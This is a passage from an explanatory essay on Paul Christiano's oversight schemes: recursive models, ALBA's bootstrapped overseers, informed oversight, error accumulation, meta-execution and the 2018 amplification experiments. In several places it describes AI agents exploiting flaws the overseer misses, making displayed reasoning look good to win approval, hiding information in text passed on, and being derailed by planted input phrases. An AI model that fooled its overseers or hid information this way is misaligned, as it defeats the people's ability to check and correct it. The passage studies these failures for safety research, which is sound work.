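The recursive models in the March 2026 paper by Yang, Srebro and Li are simpler. A model writes out a subproblem, and a fresh copy solves it without seeing the earlier work and returns only the answer. There are no pointers, so the text a copy sees must contain everything it needs. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to decide whether a set of logical constraints has a solution, by trying values one at a time and backtracking. It got 98% of easy problems right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, although its training included no hard problems. The best of the larger models they compared it with got 52.9% on the hard problems, where guessing gives 50%. Those larger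 models weren't trained on backtracking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion.

In the other experiment, all the models trained on the same positions from Go on a four-by-four board. The recursive model reproduced the full search correctly in 91.8% of cases, compared with 73.4% for a model that wrote its reasoning in one sequence. On searches longer than any in training, the recursive model was correct in 38.5% of cases and the other model in 1.0%. The recursive model processed at most 54 tokens (words or symbols) at once, while the other needed up to 16,356.

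Seeing less at once may also improve what a model learns. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Networks that saw the whole written calculation did as well as recursive ones on expressions like those in training. On calculations more than five times the maximum training length, the recursive networks were 76.4% accurate and the others were 9.7% accurate.

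The researchers traced part of the difference to shortcuts. In one test, a number from deep inside the calculation always matched the final answer during training. When they broke this link, the network with the full view still gave that number as its answer 92.7% of the time. The recursive network couldn't see the number when it gave its final answer, and it was right in 87.3% of cases. Christiano limited the controller's view largely for the reviewer's benefit, but this result suggests that the limit also keeps the controller from relying on things it should ignore. The limit would not stop a controller from hiding information in the text it passes on, as the model in the loan task did.

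None of these experiments used a reviewer's approval as the training signal. Zhang and colleagues got their main results by prompting existing models. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a larger model's runs, leaving out runs whose final answer scored zero. They trained another small model by rewarding correct final answers. Both papers on recursive models used exact records from programs that already solved the task, as the Neural Programmer-Interpreter had. The experiments are good evidence that small views and recursive calls can support long computations, but they don't show whether a controller could learn to carry out such computations from a reviewer's scores.

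The Go experiment does give a reason to score the steps. The model that reasoned in one sequence predicted the right winner in 96.9% of positions, but produced a valid proof of the right result in only 81.6%. Training on the final answer alone would also have rewarded faulty searches that reached the right answer.

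## Replacing the human reviewer with trained AI overseers

Scoring transitions by hand is slow. Counting ten thousand receipts takes 50,002 transitions, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than 800 hours. Greedy training needs only a random sample of these transitions, but the controller also has to be trained on many other kinds of question. Christiano hoped that learning algorithms would supply most of the supervision. A model trained on the reviewer's past scores can predict the scores of new transitions, so the reviewer has to score only a small share of them.

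A model trained on the reviewer's judgments saves labour, but it learns to judge only as well as the reviewer does. As controllers improve, they will take steps that a person can't assess in a minute, or perhaps at all. ALBA (algorithm learning by bootstrapped approval-maximization), which Christiano published two days after the post, replaces the reviewer with a series of increasingly capable AI overseers.

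### The ALBA loop

The scheme alternates between a fast agent, A, and a slow overseer, B:

1. A human, called B⁰, trains a fast agent A¹ by scoring its actions.
2. A¹ becomes the controller in annotated functional programming, where many calls to it work on a single question. The whole system is B¹, which is slower than A¹ but more capable.
3. B¹ scores the actions of a new agent, A². Running A² as the controller gives B², which trains A³, and so on.

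In symbols, Aⁿ = Train(Bⁿ⁻¹) and Bⁿ = Amplify(Aⁿ). Amplification builds Bⁿ from Aⁿ, and distillation trains Aⁿ⁺¹ on Bⁿ's judgments.

Suppose A² has to decide in one step whether a lunch was a business expense. To score its answer, B¹ can look up the company's definition, find out who attended and compare the two, with A¹ taking each small step. This may take hundreds of calls to A¹, which is acceptable because B¹ runs only during training and only on a sample of A²'s actions.

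Christiano's safety argument has two parts, which he called lemmas, though neither has a proof:

- **Bootstrapping lemma:** if Aⁿ is aligned, then Bⁿ is also aligned, and more capable than Aⁿ.
- **Oversight lemma:** if Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned and more capable than Aⁿ, then training on its scores makes Aⁿ aligned.

Together they support an induction. The human B⁰ is aligned with the human by definition, so A¹ is aligned, so B¹ is aligned, and so on for each further level of training. For this to be useful, each new agent has to be more capable than the last one but less capable than its overseer. Overseeing a more capable system looks much harder. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled chains of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones and estimated success rates of 9.4% to 51.7% across four games at a fixed capability gap.

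A short critique, also titled *ALBA*, questions whether the lemmas make sense, because they treat alignment as something an agent can keep while its capacity grows. A reward might match human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few strange ones that people have thought of. It may be safe to give this reward to a weak agent, but a stronger one can bring about circumstances that nobody considered. ALBA partly answers this objection because its reward isn't fixed. Each agent gets a new overseer, which ought to be able to think of more circumstances than the agent can. But this makes the argument depend even more on the oversight lemma.

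*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* makes the more practical complaint that ALBA rests on plausibility arguments and is hard to analyse formally. Analysing amplification, for example, would require a model of humans as reasoners with limited computing power, and no existing model is adequate. Christiano replied that he didn't expect a formal argument either, and was aiming for plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence. He also wrote code for the whole loop, but with only a placeholder for the training algorithm.

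### Flaws that the overseer misses

The oversight lemma is the weakest part of the induction. An overseer can be more capable than an agent in general and still misjudge some of its actions, and the agent chooses which action to take. Suppose an overseer badly overrates one action in 100,000. An agent that picks at random will almost never take one of these, but an agent that searches a million actions for the highest score will come across about ten of them, and they may well score highest.

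Christiano discussed this in two 2016 posts, *Adequate oversight* and *The informed oversight problem*. One of his examples is plagiarism. An agent that copies a passage from an obscure book needs to know only that book, but an overseer who wants to rule out copying has to check the passage against everything ever written, so being somewhat smarter than the agent doesn't help much.

To fix this, Christiano proposed showing the overseer the agent's reasoning as well as its action. If the overseer can see the agent retrieving the passage, it doesn't need to search the library. Algorithm learning is well suited to this because much of the reasoning is already written out as readable transitions. But the reasoning inside a single transition is still hidden, and if the displayed reasoning affects the score, training may teach the agent to make that reasoning look good.

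Christiano later remarked that informed oversight no longer seemed the most serious problem, but the oversight lemma still requires the overseer to know whatever the agent knows about its own action.

### How errors accumulate

Even an aligned system makes mistakes, and a long computation gives it many chances to make them. If each of t steps succeeds independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, the whole run succeeds with probability pᵗ. For 1,000 steps that are each 99.9% reliable, this is about 37%.

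Real errors aren't independent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then asked them to keep a running total as they received one word per turn. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but after 15 turns fewer than half its runs were still free of mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, later errors became more common, and larger models were no less susceptible. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the effect. Christiano's controller has only a few registers, so it would rarely see a long record of its own mistakes, but one false statement in a register could still corrupt everything that follows from it.

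Error correction changes the arithmetic completely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and chose one move. The system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. In general, if a correct answer with probability p competes against a single wrong one, the chance that the correct answer gets k votes ahead first is

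pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so the 1,000-step run above would almost never fail. The real system made no errors in over a million steps.

The formula assumes that one wrong vote doesn't make the next more likely to be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues found that overlong and badly formatted replies were often a sign that the model was confused, and discarding them reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting, because every step had exactly one right move and the researchers supplied the strategy.

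In October 2016, Christiano considered the problem that majority voting among copies of an agent works poorly when there are many acceptable next steps, as there are in most reasoning. If an agent picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, its copies will rarely agree, and counting their votes can't bring the error rate below 1%. He suggested having three copies discuss the question, propose an answer each and then vote for every proposal they approve of. If each copy goes wrong with a small probability ε, two go wrong together with a probability of roughly 3ε². The sound copies still have to recognise a bad proposal, though, and a faulty copy that is much cleverer than the other two could persuade them to approve it.

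*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more general version of this limit. Repeated sampling makes it more likely that at least one candidate answer is good, but picking it out requires some local check on soundness, such as running tests or verifying a proof. On a benchmark of real software problems, one attempt by GPT-5.4 nano succeeded 67.0% of the time, and a system of critics and comparators built from the same model reached 76.4%. Being able to run the code helps a great deal, and an overseer judging whether a lunch was a business expense has no comparable test.

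Errors can also grow from one level of ALBA to the next. Suppose every judgment by B¹ uses ten calls to A¹, and one bad call makes the judgment wrong. If A¹ fails once in a million calls, B¹ fails about ten times in a million judgments. An A² that copied B¹ faithfully would have the same failure rate as B¹, B² would fail about ten times as often, and by B⁶ most judgments would be wrong.

Random errors by the overseer do less harm when an agent is trained on scores than when it is trained to copy. As Christiano pointed out, an overseer that fails at random 1% of the time changes an action's average score by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent still has good reason to avoid actions that usually score much lower. But if the overseer consistently overrates a certain kind of step, averaging doesn't remove the error, and training steers the agent towards that kind of step.

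### Malicious inputs and meta-execution

An attacker could deliberately cause a failure by submitting a forged receipt containing text that reliably confuses the controller. Voting would not help, since every copy would read the same text. Christiano gives the example of an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". An agent trained on an overseer's judgments inherits this kind of weakness, because it also learns how the overseer responds to the phrase.

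In late 2016, Christiano proposed meta-execution, which extends annotated functional programming with a level of indirection. The machine gives the agent the question "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" rather than the input itself. The agent works on this question by following pointers and messaging other copies of itself, each of which sees a small part of the whole. One copy might see a single word, and another might see only "the assertion that #1 satisfies #2". With luck, the system can work out what a sentence means without any copy reading a dangerous phrase in it.

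Agents are immutable, like the terms of the earlier model. When an agent answers a question, the machine keeps the original and creates a new agent that remembers the exchange, so later computations can question either one. Each agent also has a budget of operations and must reply immediately when it runs out, even if the reply only explains why it needs more.

Indirection makes an attack harder but not impossible. Some copies still have to read the pieces, and an argument can be misleading even if every part looks reasonable. Christiano hoped that agents could vary their wording at random, so an attacker couldn't easily force any particular phrase to appear. He later added that meta-execution clearly couldn't solve the problem on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

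Ought's taxonomy describes the same ideas for human workers who each have 15 minutes. Its nested messages come from annotated functional programming. In these terms, meta-execution replaces each worker with an organisation of workers that decides what the original worker should do.

Pointers can also make supervision less work. If a worker chooses an action without looking at what a pointer refers to, the choice doesn't depend on those contents, so the system can save the response and reuse it. In Ought's example, the responses saved from two cases, an empty list and a non-empty one, contain the general procedure for finding a list's length. For judgments that can't be reused this way, Ought suggests evaluating a few contributions in depth and training a model to predict the results from signals that are easier to obtain, much as Christiano had hoped to do with the reviewer's scores. Ought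 also warns that every extra call is another chance to fail, so reliability has to improve along with capability.

### The 2018 experiments

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) used five algorithmic tasks to test whether a system could learn from its own amplified answers. The tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the values of variables defined in terms of one another.

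In another task, the agent received a rule σ for rearranging 64 items and had to say where an item would end up after up to 63 applications of the rule. Nobody supplied the answers to these questions. Instead, a hand-written program, standing in for the human, split each question into easier ones:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

For example, to find the effect of eight applications, the program queried the agent for the effect of four, then for the effect of four more starting from that result. The program could look up a single application directly. At first the agent's answers were random, so the combined system could solve only questions that didn't require the agent's help. The agent learned to copy the combined system's answers, which let the system solve slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeated. A second network learned to imitate how the program split questions, so the researchers didn't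 have to call the program every time.

The agent learned all five tasks nearly as quickly as a network trained on correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Its training took 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This is good evidence that the loop can increase an agent's capability without an outside source of answers. The program already contained a method for splitting up the problems in each task, so the experiment did not test whether people can split up realistic ones, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

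Accuracy dropped slightly between levels. The agent was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and the amplified system did slightly worse on questions one level deeper, where it needed several correct answers from the agent. These losses didn't stop the agent from learning, but the deepest questions needed only a handful of levels.

The experiments also left out the most distinctive parts of the 2016 proposal. The agent imitated the amplified system's answers, and no overseer scored its actions. Christiano and colleagues described this as a simplification and expected many important applications to use a learned reward instead. The trained agent could also solve a problem by a completely different method, and it answered without writing out the intermediate questions, so a reviewer would have had no steps to inspect.

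The choice between imitation and approval matters for safety. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares what each would produce with perfect training. Imitation would produce an enormous tree of humans consulting other humans, while approval would produce a tree in which humans alternate with models trained to get their approval, which gives each model an incentive to fool the human above it. Approval may still produce better answers, because people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had themselves. Hubinger notes that the approval tree turns back into the human one if the overseer scores each answer by how close it comes to what the overseer would have said before seeing it. This removes the incentive to fool the overseer, but it also loses the good ideas that the overseer would not have had.

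### Steven Byrnes's objections

In a 2026 essay, Steven Byrnes tries to separate approval-directed agents from Christiano's training schemes. The essay leaves two difficulties open. The AI's learned model of its overseer may diverge from the real overseer, and the overseer's competence limits what the AI can do. For example, if an AI inventing new nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a model of a present-day human gives it no way to tell whether that is sensible.

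Byrnes still values the idea as a possible safeguard against manipulation, and he cites human pride as evidence that minds can work this way. He points out that some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. A commenter replied that there is no obvious way to correct the imagined judge if its approval drifts away from what is actually good.

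Amplification offers an answer to both difficulties. The overseer in ALBA, which isn't a frozen copy of one person, can keep scoring new samples of the agent's behaviour, and this gives training a chance to correct the agent when it drifts. The overseer also doesn't have to stay at human level. An amplified overseer could investigate the nanotechnology proposal by asking what the proposal predicts, which known results bear on it and how someone might test it cheaply.

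Byrnes doesn't accept this, because he thinks systems trained by amplification would never become powerful enough to matter much. One of his reasons is that imitating people doesn't teach a system to keep learning as they do. A physicist can study a strange idea for months until it makes sense, but an amplified overseer would have to reach the same understanding through many short pieces of work, none of which involves understanding the whole idea.

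The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether hard judgments can be split up. The 2018 experiments assumed they could, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists which tasks can be usefully split as an open question. Experiments with learned overseers have not progressed far enough to help answer it, since the agents in Heath's small pilot avoided cheating but lost most of their ability to do the task. If some judgments can't be split, ALBA's overseers will stop improving at them, and an agent trained past that point will be more capable than the system scoring it.
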